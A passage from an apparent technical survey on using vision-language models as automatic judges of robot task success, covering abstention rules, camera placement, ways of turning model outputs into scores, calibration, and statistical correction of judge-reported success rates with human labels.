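The order of the cameras matters too. Liang and colleagues changed which camera filled the main input on 18 clips. For all seven judges they tested, this changed the predicted direction of progress more often than rerunning the same input did. A laboratory should therefore keep each camera in the same position in the prompt throughout a comparison.

### What "unable to judge" would require

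A judge that can answer "unable to judge" needs a clear rule for when to do so. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests whether models abstain from questions about a robot's surroundings, and its prompt is a usable template. It tells the model to rely only on what is visible and not to guess. The model should abstain if the critical evidence is hidden, too small, blurred, cropped out or absent, and it should name the reason. If the reason is "cropped out", for instance, the laboratory can widen the crop and ask again.

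Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often models choose "cannot determine" when it is the right answer. They placed furniture between the camera and an object until less than 5% of the object was visible, then asked about the object's position or size. GPT-5-mini chose "cannot determine" 8.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 21.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 51.4%.

A prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its figure to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. If all errors cost the same, this trade is worthwhile only when more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable:

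11.5 / (11.5 + 22.0) = 0.34.

In most laboratories the share should be far smaller. The trade can still make sense where a wrong verdict does much more harm than asking a person to look.

The models did well when asked only whether the object was visible. This suggests asking about visibility in a separate call and having a program turn a "no" into "unable to judge", so that the model never has to choose between giving a verdict and abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would need a trial on robot footage.

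*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Progress-Bench, a test set for progress scores. A model gets a demonstration of a task, as pictures or written steps, and one image from another moment. It has to estimate progress, or answer "N/A" if the two don't match. To make unanswerable cases, the researchers named a different object in the written steps, or edited the image to recolour, replace or remove the key object. They report both how many of these cases a model catches and how many answerable ones it wrongly rejects.

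Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested 14 VLMs, and most gave a progress score even in unanswerable cases. InternVL3.5-38B caught relatively many of these cases, but it also rejected 38% of the answerable ones. With picture demonstrations, it rejected 0.5% of answerable cases when the image came from the same camera as the demonstration and 51% when it came from another camera, apparently because it treated an unfamiliar angle as a mismatch. The researchers trained their own 3-billion-parameter model to reject cases more selectively, and it rejected 0.1% of answerable cases with the same camera and 11.7% with a different one.

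These cases test whether the scene matches the task, not whether the camera shows the result. A recoloured apple is the wrong object even in full view, and the right apple may be hidden behind the arm. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction. A laboratory with several cameras can build the missing test from its own rollouts by sending the judge one view that shows the result and one that hides it. The judge should give a verdict on the first and abstain on the second.

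### Choosing views before recording

Most of this work needs only a few photographs and some staged attempts.

1. For each requirement in the judge's question, write down what the camera has to show and when. "The peg is fully in" needs a close view at the end. "The cup never tipped" needs the whole attempt.
2. Arrange a success and its nearest failures by hand, such as a peg that stops two millimetres short. Put the robot's arm where it will finish, and photograph each arrangement from every possible camera position.
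3. Ask someone who doesn't know the answers to sort the photographs. Move the cameras until that person can do it. If no position works, have the arm back away before the recording stops, or add a sensor.
4. Place a second camera at a wide angle to the first, so that an object behind the gripper in one view appears beside it in the other. Treat a wrist camera as an addition, because it often loses sight of the object or the target.
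5. Find the briefest event that could change the verdict, and set the gap between frames shorter than that. Store the full, uncropped video so that a later judge can use more of it.
6. Run the staged attempts through the judge with each camera alone and then with all of them, including some views that hide the result. Fix the frame count, the camera order and any cropping before the first real rollout.

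## Turning the model's answer into a score

A program has to turn the model's output into a number, and how it does this can matter as much as the choice of model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on 500 pairs of robot videos, measuring how often a VLM, Qwen 3.6, gave the higher score to the attempt that got further. It was right 70.8% of the time when it picked a single grade, 74.7% when the score was the probability of the word "True", and 87.4% when the score was the average of all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. The last method also used eight runs per pair, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain, but the gain didn't require retraining the model.

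### Similarity between an image and a sentence

The oldest readout doesn't involve a question at all. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for text, and its training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as a reward:

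reward = (text vector · image vector) / (length of text vector × length of image vector).

They call the method VLM-RM. With this reward and one sentence per task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", they trained a simulated humanoid to hold poses. One of the researchers then watched 100 rollouts per task and counted a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and zero for crossing the arms and for standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible, because the humanoid has round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell them apart.

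The similarity also depends on things that have nothing to do with the task. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The size of the model mattered even more, since the three smaller CLIP models tested all had a success rate of zero.

Goal-baseline regularisation is meant to remove some of the irrelevant detail. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let *g*, *b* and *s* be the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let P(*s*) be the point closest to *s* on the straight line through *b* and *g*. The reward is then

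R = 1 − ½ |α P(*s*) + (1 − α) *s* − *g*|².

With α = 0, the score is the plain cosine, because |*s* − *g*|² = 2 − 2(*s* · *g*). With α = 1, the score depends only on the position of *s* along the line from baseline to goal. To illustrate the effect with an invented three-dimensional example, let *g* = (1, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 1, 0), with the third dimension standing for the background.

| Image | Vector *s* | R at α = 0 | R at α = 1 |
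|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, unusual background | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half standing, plain background | (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The plain cosine scores the wrong image higher because of the background, and the regularised reward corrects this. Projecting onto the line may also remove something relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune. None of the humanoid success rates above used regularisation. In a separate test on kneeling, regularisation brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for small models, but they did not show that it trained a better policy.

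*GROVE* (2025) adds constraints written by a language model. For example, a rule about joint positions could distinguish crossed arms from hanging ones. But such a rule needs data from the robot or the simulator, so a judge that has only a camera can't use it.

Similarity scores have transferred poorly to real robot arms. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners*, tested LIV, a CLIP-style model tuned on videos of people, on robot demonstrations with written goals. Its scores ordered the frames no better than chance. Similarity scores also have no natural pass mark, so someone has to label some rollouts to set one before the scores can be used to judge success.

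### The probability of one word

A VLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. RoboJev's score uses only the logits for "true" (z₁) and "false" (z₀) at the position of the answer. Chen converts them into a probability of success:

p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)].

The biases b₀ and b₁ shift the balance between the two answers, and the temperature T controls how extreme the probabilities are. In the released model T is 0.9 and both biases are close to zero. If the logits are 1.2 for "true" and 0.3 for "false", then

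p = exp(1.333) / [exp(0.333) + exp(1.333)] = 3.79 / (1.40 + 3.79) = 0.73.

With T = 1 the result would be 0.71. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the rollouts, so it has no effect on AUROC.

TOPReward applies a similar idea to progress. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give the model a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether the statement is true. They repeat this for longer and longer opening parts of the video, and each time record

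r = log P("True" | video so far, instruction).

RoboJev compares "true" only with "false", whereas TOPReward measures the probability of "true" against everything the model might write next. If a change of format makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes", TOPReward's score falls even if the model is just as confident of success. This may help explain why TOPReward is sensitive to chat templates, the markers that wrap a message as a turn in a conversation. Adding a template to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt lowered the correlation between TOPReward's scores and the order of the frames from 0.945 to 0.500. Google's interface to Gemini requires a chat template, and TOPReward did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro than a method that has the model write out percentages.

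Chen and colleagues also tried a variant that used the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that if the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple is in view, even if nobody has peeled it.

TOPReward's score depends on the instruction. On 150 successful rollouts, the mean log-probability was −1.68 (about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with one from another task. This is an easier test than swapping one object for another in the same instruction.

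Chen and colleagues draw a progress curve by rescaling each rollout's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Reading the rescaled curve as a probability can be very misleading, as two invented rollouts show.

| Rollout | Log-probabilities | Rescaled scores | Final probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −6.0, −2.0, −0.1 | 0, 0.68, 1 | 90% |
| Failure | −6.0, −5.5, −5.0 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0.7% |

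Both curves end at 1, although the model gave the second rollout almost no chance of success. Rescaling also needs the whole rollout, so it can't be done while the robot is still moving. Chen and colleagues use it only for plots and for measuring how well the scores follow the order of the frames.

For success detection, they add two other quantities. One is how much the gap between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" grows from the start of the video to the end, and the other is the gap between "Yes" and "No" for the full video. On 279 rollouts of low-cost arms, this gave an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. They standardise each quantity across all the rollouts in the test before adding them, so a rollout's score depends on which others are in the batch, and a score of zero doesn't mark the line between success and failure.

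TOPReward did far worse on RRM-Bench-1K. Using the same Qwen model, Liang and colleagues found that TOPReward's final scores picked out the most complete attempt less often than chance. Among failures with a missing effect or a broken constraint, at least half scored as high as a typical success. The two results don't contradict each other, because Liang and colleagues tested the progress score rather than the combined one, on different robots and failures. But a good AUROC for the combined score doesn't show that the progress curve is reliable. The score's usefulness also depends on the model. Kwok and colleagues report that with Qwen 3.6, the probability of "True" jumped to 1.0 almost immediately and then carried no information about the rest of the rollout.

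### A grade, or the average of all the grades

A judge that picks one grade from 1 to 5 gives many rollouts the same score. The model's probabilities for the grades contain more information. Suppose it assigns these to two rollouts (the numbers are invented):

| Rollout | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
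| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.45 |

The most likely grade is a tie, but the expected grade puts A well ahead. It is the sum of each grade times its probability. LLM-as-a-Verifier uses 20 grades and averages the result over K runs and C separate criteria:

score = (1/CK) × Σ P(grade | criterion, rollout) × value of the grade,

where the sum runs over all criteria, runs and grades. Kwok and colleagues label the grades with letters instead of numbers so that a program can read a probability for each one.

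Their clearest demonstration comes from software, not robots. They asked a model 100 times to compare a correct and an incorrect attempt at speeding up a database query.

| Readout | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected grade, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected grade improves on the single grade, but by less than it appears, because breaking the single grade's ties by coin toss would have produced about 56 correct results. The single grade never ranked the wrong attempt higher, whereas the expected grade did so in 31 runs. A laboratory that can have a person judge the ties may therefore prefer the single grade.

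Ties may also account for part of the gap between 70.8% and 87.4% on robot videos. In a second result on robots, Kwok and colleagues used expected grades and eight runs to cut RoboReward 8B's mean absolute error from 1.11 to 0.72. But Lee and colleagues had measured an error of 0.665 for that model on the same benchmark with ordinary grades, so the two set-ups must differ somehow. The drop from 1.11 is therefore weak evidence that expected grades improve on RoboReward as its developers ran it.

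Averaging over more runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. On the software tasks, going from one run to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Splitting the question into three criteria raised accuracy from about 76% to 78.3%.

Partial success and doubt can produce the same expected grade. If the arm blocks the view of the sink, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to grade 1 and 0.5 to grade 5. The expected grade is 3, the same as for a mug plainly visible halfway to the sink. Storing all the probabilities keeps the two cases distinct. Some companies' interfaces don't provide them, so the model has to write its grade as text, sometimes after reasoning about the video, as SOLE-R1 does.

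### Progress from shuffled frames

The most direct way to get a progress score is to show the model a video and ask for a percentage at each frame. Ma and colleagues found that when the frames are shown in order, the percentages rise from start to finish whatever the robot does. Successful and failed rollouts therefore produced almost the same results.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) puts the video's frames in random order, so the model can't infer how late a frame is from its position in the list. Only the first frame keeps its place and its label. Without it, the direction of time would often be ambiguous, since a video of a robot opening a drawer, played backwards, looks like one of a robot closing it. The model then writes a percentage for each frame in turn, with all the frames and its earlier answers in its context. On one large dataset, asking about each frame separately, without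 this context, gave scores that barely correlated with the order of the frames (−0.08, compared with 0.74 for GVL).

That correlation is the value-order correlation, or VOC, which Ma and colleagues introduced to test progress scores without human labels:

VOC = rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true order of the frames.

Value-order correlation (VOC) is 1 if each frame scores higher than the one before and −1 if each scores lower. Suppose five frames of a successful rollout get scores of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100. The 60 and 40 are in the wrong order, so VOC is 0.9.

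In most successful demonstrations, later frames are closer to the goal, so a good judge should have a high VOC. But any scores that rise with time also have a high VOC, even if they ignore the video. Suppose the robot lifts a mug, carries it, drops it and knocks it further away, and the correct scores are 0, 30, 60, 20 and 10. These scores have a VOC of only 0.1, while scores that simply increase with every frame have a VOC of 1.

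Liang and colleagues included such a clock in their benchmark, which computes VOC with ordinary linear correlation. The clock scored 1.000 on successful rollouts, higher than any of the judges, although it can't detect a setback or tell a complete attempt from an incomplete one. RoboReward had a VOC of 0.807, among the highest of the specialised judges, but was the worst of them at detecting setbacks. Developers who report only VOC have therefore not shown that their judge follows the task.

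Shuffling makes the test harder to pass by counting frames, but the model can still put frames in order from the arm's movement alone, without checking whether the task is getting done. This matters because Ma and colleagues also use VOC to detect success, rejecting rollouts with a VOC below 0.5. They reason that a failed rollout contains repeated or irregular movements, so its frames are hard to put in order. But a robot that carries a mug smoothly to the wrong place would probably pass, because its frames are easy to order. On six simulated tasks with two-armed robots, 71% of the verdicts were correct, or 75% with one worked example in the prompt. On software tasks, Kwok and colleagues found that the mean VOC of their own progress score was only slightly higher for successful attempts (0.848) than for failed ones (0.769).

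Worked examples help GVL most on hard tasks. On 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, the median VOC was 0.12 without an example and 0.37 with one. The example can also be a video of a person doing the task. On a subset of 13 tasks, a human example raised the average from 0.36 to 0.44, and a robot example to 0.54.

Newer models may no longer need the shuffling. Liang and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash both ways on RRM-Bench-1K.

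| Gemini 3.8 Flash | VOC on successes | Kendall's τ for final completeness | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled frames (GVL) | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Frames in order | 0.891 | 0.601 | 0.305 |

The higher VOC could come from the model inferring progress from the order of the frames, but a model that relied only on order would score zero in the other two columns. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling. Still, a laboratory with a recent model should try both shuffled and chronological frames before adopting GVL.

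### Comparing two observations

It is often easier to tell which of two images is closer to the goal than to give either one a percentage. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) collects a VLM's preferences between pairs of observations and trains a separate reward model on them. The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each observation a utility *u* and assumes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

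Training adjusts the utilities to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. If the VLM prefers A to B in nine comparisons out of ten, the fitted gap between their utilities is ln 9, or about 2.2. The trained model can then score a single new image without calling the VLM again, and a policy can use that score as its reward.

Only differences between utilities are meaningful. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, so no particular value means success. If every attempt in the training data failed, the best failure still gets the highest utility. Liang and colleagues also warn that the utilities can validly order only observations like those in the training comparisons.

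A score that looks like a probability may not be one. Kwok and colleagues scale their expected grades to lie between 0 and 1 before using the Bradley–Terry formula. The largest possible gap between two grades is then 1, so a perfect rollout beats a worthless one with a "probability" of only 0.73. The scaling doesn't change which rollout ranks higher, but it makes the number unreliable as a measure of confidence.

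Comparing every pair of 20 rollouts takes 190 comparisons. To reduce this number, Kwok and colleagues first compare each rollout with two others, once in each position in the prompt, so that a bias toward either position tends to cancel out. They then compare all the rollouts with a few leaders from the first round. With three leaders, the two rounds take at most 74 comparisons in total.

Comparisons between moments of the same rollout can also produce a progress curve. Robo-Dopamine returns a number H between −1 and 1 for the change from one moment to the next. A positive H is a share of the distance left to the goal, and a negative H is a share of the progress made so far:

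new progress = p + H(1 − p) if H is positive, or p + Hp if H is negative.

If progress starts at 0, two steps of +0.5 raise it to 0.5 and then 0.75, and a step of −0.5 lowers it to 0.375. If the judge misses that last step, the curve stays at 0.75, and every later value builds on that error.

Two frames also give less context than a whole sequence. All seven VLMs that Liang and colleagues tested caught more setbacks with two frames but raised more false alarms. Another model, Jev 1.14, gave the same answer under both methods on only about two thirds of the steps. If the method changes partway through an experiment, the scores before and after are therefore not directly comparable.

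### Calibration and the cut-off

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often rollouts succeed. Of all the rollouts that get a probability of about 0.8, about 80% should be successes. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a judge is from this. A program sorts the rollouts into bins by probability, usually ten, and computes

ECE = Σ (share of rollouts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − mean probability in the bin|.

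Suppose half of the rollouts get a probability of 0.9 and 85% of them succeed, while the other half get 0.2 and 40% of them succeed. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125.

A low ECE alone doesn't make a judge useful. In Chen's test on unseen laboratories, 263 of the 459 rollouts succeeded. A program that gave every rollout a 0.573 probability of success would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish successes from failures.

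RoboJev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 on the familiar SO-101 arm and 0.148 in the unseen laboratories, where its probabilities were often too low. If every probability were too low by exactly 0.148, a cut-off of 0.5 would be equivalent to a cut-off of 0.648 on the corrected probabilities. The real errors vary from bin to bin.

| RoboJev's probability | Actual chance of success | Verdict at 0.5 |
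|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | success |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | failure |
| 0.36 | 0.51 | failure |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | failure |

The judge now rejects every rollout scored between 0.35 and 0.5, although each is more likely to be a success than a failure. A cut-off of 0.35 would fix this. The average probability would also be too low, at about 43% when the true success rate is 57%.

Correcting this kind of error requires changing the bias, because adjusting the temperature can't fix it. With both biases at zero, a rollout whose two logits are equal scores exactly 0.5 at any temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't move any rollout across the cut-off. In this example, adding about 0.56 to the bias for "true" would raise a probability of 0.35 to 0.5. The order of the rollouts stays the same, which is why RoboJev can have a respectable AUROC of 0.890 in the unseen laboratories and still need a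 new cut-off. Chen likewise recommends choosing the cut-off with labelled rollouts from the new setting.

### Which score for which use

Some judges return several of these scores. Robometer, for example, returns progress, success and a preference, so a laboratory has to pick the one that suits its purpose.

| Use | Score to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Counting successes | Probability of "true" against "false" | Set the cut-off on local labelled rollouts |
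| Filtering training data | Probability or expected grade for the finished rollout | Compare rollouts of the same task only |
| Choosing the best of several attempts | Expected grade, or direct comparison | Show each pair in both orders, and check that the winner succeeded |
| Grading partial success | Expected grade | Store all the probabilities, because a middle grade may mean doubt |
| Rewarding a policy during an attempt | Progress score, or utility learned from comparisons | Test on rollouts with setbacks, not just with VOC |
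| Monitoring a running robot | Score computed only from frames seen so far | Don't rescale by the rollout's highest and lowest scores |
| Training a simulated body to hold a pose | Image-text similarity | Use a large model and realistic textures |

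## Checking the judge and correcting the success rates it reports

A laboratory that labels some of its own rollouts to set a cut-off can use similar labels to check the success rates that the judge reports. These rates can be far from the truth even when the judge is fairly good. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful rollouts and 36% of failed ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.77, the same as the best score on FailBench. Now suppose it scores 1,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time.

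| | Rollouts | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 180 |
| Failures | 800 | 288 |
| Total | 1,000 | 468 |

The judge reports a success rate of 46.8%, more than twice the true rate. Only 180 of the 468 accepted rollouts (38%) are real successes, so a training set filtered by this judge would contain more failures than successes.

### Working back to the true rate

Let *p* be the true success rate, *t* the share of successes that the judge accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. The observed rate *q* is then

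q = p × t + (1 − p) × f,

and solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the example, this is (0.468 − 0.36) / (0.90 − 0.36) = 0.108 / 0.54 = 0.20.

The errors also make policies look more alike. If a second policy truly succeeds 40% of the time, the judge passes 57.6% of its rollouts, so a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 10.8. Every gap is multiplied by *t* − *f*, here 0.54, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Detecting the difference between the policies therefore takes about four times as many rollouts as it would with perfect labels. Dividing by 0.54 restores the gap but magnifies the random variation equally, so it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed.

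The formula makes *q* a linear function of *p*, so if *t* and *f* are the same for every policy, the judge's success rates will correlate almost perfectly with the true ones, given enough rollouts, even if every rate is wrong. A high correlation with human results is therefore good evidence for a ranking but not for the success rates.

### Policies that fail in different ways

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every policy. This often won't hold, because judges miss some kinds of failure much more often than others. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of rollouts in which the robot drops the object and 62% of near misses, such as a mug left on the rim of the sink. If the labelled sample has equal numbers of both, *f* is 36%. The table applies that figure to three policies, each with *t* at 90%.

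| Policy | True success rate | Near misses among its failures | Passed by the judge | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 46.8% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 63.4% | 51% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 45.1% | 17% |

Policy C succeeds twice as often as B, but B's corrected rate is three times C's. The uncorrected rates also put them in the wrong order. The formula gives B's true success rate, 20%, when it uses B's own false-acceptance rate of 56.8%. A policy that always dropped things could get a negative corrected rate, which would be an obvious sign that the error rates don't apply to it.

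The policies researchers want to compare often fail in different ways. A better-trained policy may fail mostly by near misses because it no longer makes cruder mistakes. So the laboratory needs labelled rollouts from each policy, or at least an estimate of how each one fails.

### Collecting the labels

1. Draw rollouts at random from every policy in the comparison. Labelling only the rollouts that look doubtful would overstate the error rates.
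2. Hide the policy's name and the judge's verdict from the people doing the labelling. Have them record the type of each failure, such as a drop, a wrong object, a wrong destination or a near miss.
3. Use one part of the labels to choose the cut-off and the rest to measure *t* and *f*. A judge looks better than it is when the same rollouts serve both purposes.
4. Calculate *f* separately for each type of failure. If a type is rare, stage some extra examples, but leave them out of the overall rate. Even if the judge rejects all of 30 failures of one type, it could still accept up to about 10% of such failures in the long run.
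5. Keep the model version, prompt, frames and cut-off fixed from then on. After any change, measure the error rates again.

The best cut-off depends on the use. For comparing policies, a large *t* − *f* is a good target because it preserves the gaps between their success rates. For filtering, a low *f* matters more. Suppose a stricter cut-off accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. The balanced accuracy is almost unchanged at 0.775, but the judge now accepts 120 successes and 40 failures from the original 1,000 rollouts. The accepted set is 75% real successes instead of 38%, but it contains 60 fewer successes than before.

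The share of accepted rollouts that are real successes also depends on how often the policy succeeds. With the original cut-off and a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, that share would be 91%. A filter that works well on a strong policy's rollouts can therefore do badly on a weak policy's, even if its error rates stay the same.

### What a hundred labels can do

A small labelled sample gives only rough error rates. Suppose people label 100 random rollouts from the 20% policy and find 20 successes and 80 failures. The estimate of *f* is then accurate to about plus or minus 11 percentage points, and an error in *f* causes an error about 1.5 times as large in the corrected success rate. If the judge then scores 1,000 more rollouts, the corrected success rate is 20%, plus or minus 17 points. Using only the 100 human labels gives the same estimate with a margin of only 8 points.

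A method called prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. It combines a small number of trusted results with many cheap predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots, with real trials as the trusted results and simulated trials as the predictions. The same arithmetic works for human labels and a judge's verdicts, if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

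estimate = mean verdict on the unlabelled rollouts + mean of (label − verdict) on the labelled ones.

The second term, called the rectifier, measures the judge's bias. If the judge accepted 47 of the 100 labelled rollouts and people counted 20 successes among them, the rectifier is 0.20 − 0.47 = −0.27. Adding it to the mean verdict of 0.468 gives about 0.20. The method doesn't assume that error rates carry over from another policy, but it needs a random labelled sample from each policy.

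This table compares approximate 95% margins of error for the two methods and for human labels alone. The second judge is right on 95% of successes and 95% of failures.

| Use of the 100 labels | Judge at 0.77 | Judge at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the labels, ignore the judge | ±8 points | ±8 points |
| Measure *t* and *f*, then apply the correction | ±17 points | ±6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±10 points | ±5 points |

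For this policy, adding verdicts from a judge at FailBench's best level gives a worse estimate than using 100 human labels alone. Badithela and colleagues explain that combining verdicts with labels helps only if the differences between them vary less than the labels themselves. Here the variance is 0.24 for the differences and 0.16 for the labels. Giving the verdicts less weight would avoid the problem and could, with unlimited verdicts, reduce the number of labels needed by about a fifth. However, when Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that chooses the weight from the data, its confidence intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have.

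Their own experiments show similar limits. In a test with 60 real trials of a policy that picks up objects and up to 700 simulated ones, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision as real trials alone. It saved over 20% at a correlation of 0.59 and nothing at about zero. Adding more simulations helped only up to a point, because the rectifier still depended on the real trials. A laboratory can calculate the two variances from its first few dozen labels to see whether the judge is worth using for this purpose.

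Typical robot experiments are too small to measure a success rate precisely. Badithela and colleagues report that researchers usually compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials. With 25 trials and a true success rate of 20%, the same calculations give a margin of error of about 16 points, even if every label is correct.

### Can more judges replace human labels?

A majority vote corrects errors only when most judges get the rollout right. The strongest models on FailBench scored 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would score about 0.83. The vote Navasardyan and colleagues ran reached only 0.78, two points above the best single model.

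Voting helps less than expected because the judges make many of the same errors. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 were both wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong, compared with about 14% if their errors were independent. All three judges in the vote were wrong on 134 attempts, roughly three times as many as independent errors would produce. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55. If the images don't show whether a part is seated, adding two more judges helps very little.

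Disagreement between judges is useful for deciding which rollouts a person should check. Those rollouts are harder to judge than average, so they shouldn't be mixed into the random sample used to estimate error rates.

### AutoEval's agreement with people

AutoEval, the automated test station described earlier, shows how accurate a carefully checked judge can be on a few fixed tasks. Zhou and colleagues used a success classifier only if its accuracy was above 95%. They tested each classifier on about 100 held-out images and also ran it while a person moved the robot through the task. If a classifier fell short, they collected the images it got wrong and trained it again. The 95% figure is uncertain, since a classifier that gets 95 of 100 images right could have a true accuracy from about 89% to 98%.

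They then evaluated six policies on five tasks, with 50 rollouts per combination, and compared the results with evaluations run by people. The average correlation was 0.942. They also measured how badly the automatic results misordered the policies. For each policy, they found the largest true gap in success rate between it and any policy that the automatic results ranked on the wrong side of it. These gaps averaged 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

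The published counts are less reassuring about individual success rates. AutoEval and people counted the same number of successes in 18 of the 30 combinations of policy and task. AutoEval counted more in ten and fewer in two, so its errors tended to overstate success. The largest difference was for a policy called Open π₀ on folding a cloth, where AutoEval counted 12 successes out of 50 and people counted 3. AutoEval's count moved the policy from fourth place to second on that task.

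Across the five tasks, people counted 126 successes in 250 rollouts for Open π₀ and 127 for another policy, MiniVLA, practically a tie. AutoEval counted 141 and 128, which gives Open π₀ a lead of five percentage points. The automatic resets between rollouts may explain part of the difference because, as Navasardyan and colleagues point out, the comparison covers the whole system and not just the classifier.

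AutoEval also shows that a success rate can change for reasons unrelated to the judge. Zhou and colleagues evaluated one policy nine times in a row and found that the results drifted after about eight hours, which they attributed to overheating motors. They now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. A laboratory can detect such drift by rerunning a reference policy throughout a long comparison.

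### Judging generated video

Some researchers avoid most real trials by running the policy inside a world model, which generates video of what the robot's camera would show after each action. The judge scores the generated video. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the paper now called *WorldGym*, first tested GPT-4o as the judge on recordings with known outcomes. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the successes from the LIBERO simulator and 81% of those from a real robot. Navasardyan and colleagues put its balanced accuracy on the real recordings at 0.89, which would mean that it accepted about 3% of the failures.

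That check doesn't cover errors in the generated video. Quevedo and colleagues compared estimated success rates with the true ones in LIBERO for OpenVLA, a policy whose rollouts were part of the world model's training data. They then added random noise to its actions, which made the policy much worse.

| Policy and tasks | True success rate | Estimate from generated video |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
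| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with the most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues stress that the order is correct within the first four rows and within the last three, but it is wrong across the two groups. The original policy has an average estimate of 42% and a true rate of about 67%, while the slightly noisy version has an average estimate of 50% and a true rate of about 9%. The estimates are imprecise, so the reversal could be chance, but they clearly don't show the true gap of 58 points.

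The judge's measured error rates can't explain a jump from 9% to 50%. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the world model tends to generate false successes when given unfamiliar actions. The judge may then correctly describe a video that doesn't show what the robot would have done. Correcting for this requires real rollouts paired with generated ones, as in the method Badithela and colleagues use for simulators.

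The prompt introduces another bias. Because the video had a low resolution, GPT-4o was instructed to ignore the identity of objects when necessary, so putting any object in the basket could count as success. This rule would not penalize a policy that ignores which object the robot's instruction names.

A stronger judge doesn't remove the problem. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reuses the WorldGym prompt but replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, and shows Claude three frames from each rollout. It tests three policies on 17 real-robot tasks with five world models. When the world models generated video in only two sampling steps, the success rates from some still agreed with the real ones and ranked the policies correctly, while those from others no longer did either. The judge was the same throughout, so the difference came from the video.

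### Filtering a robot's own practice data

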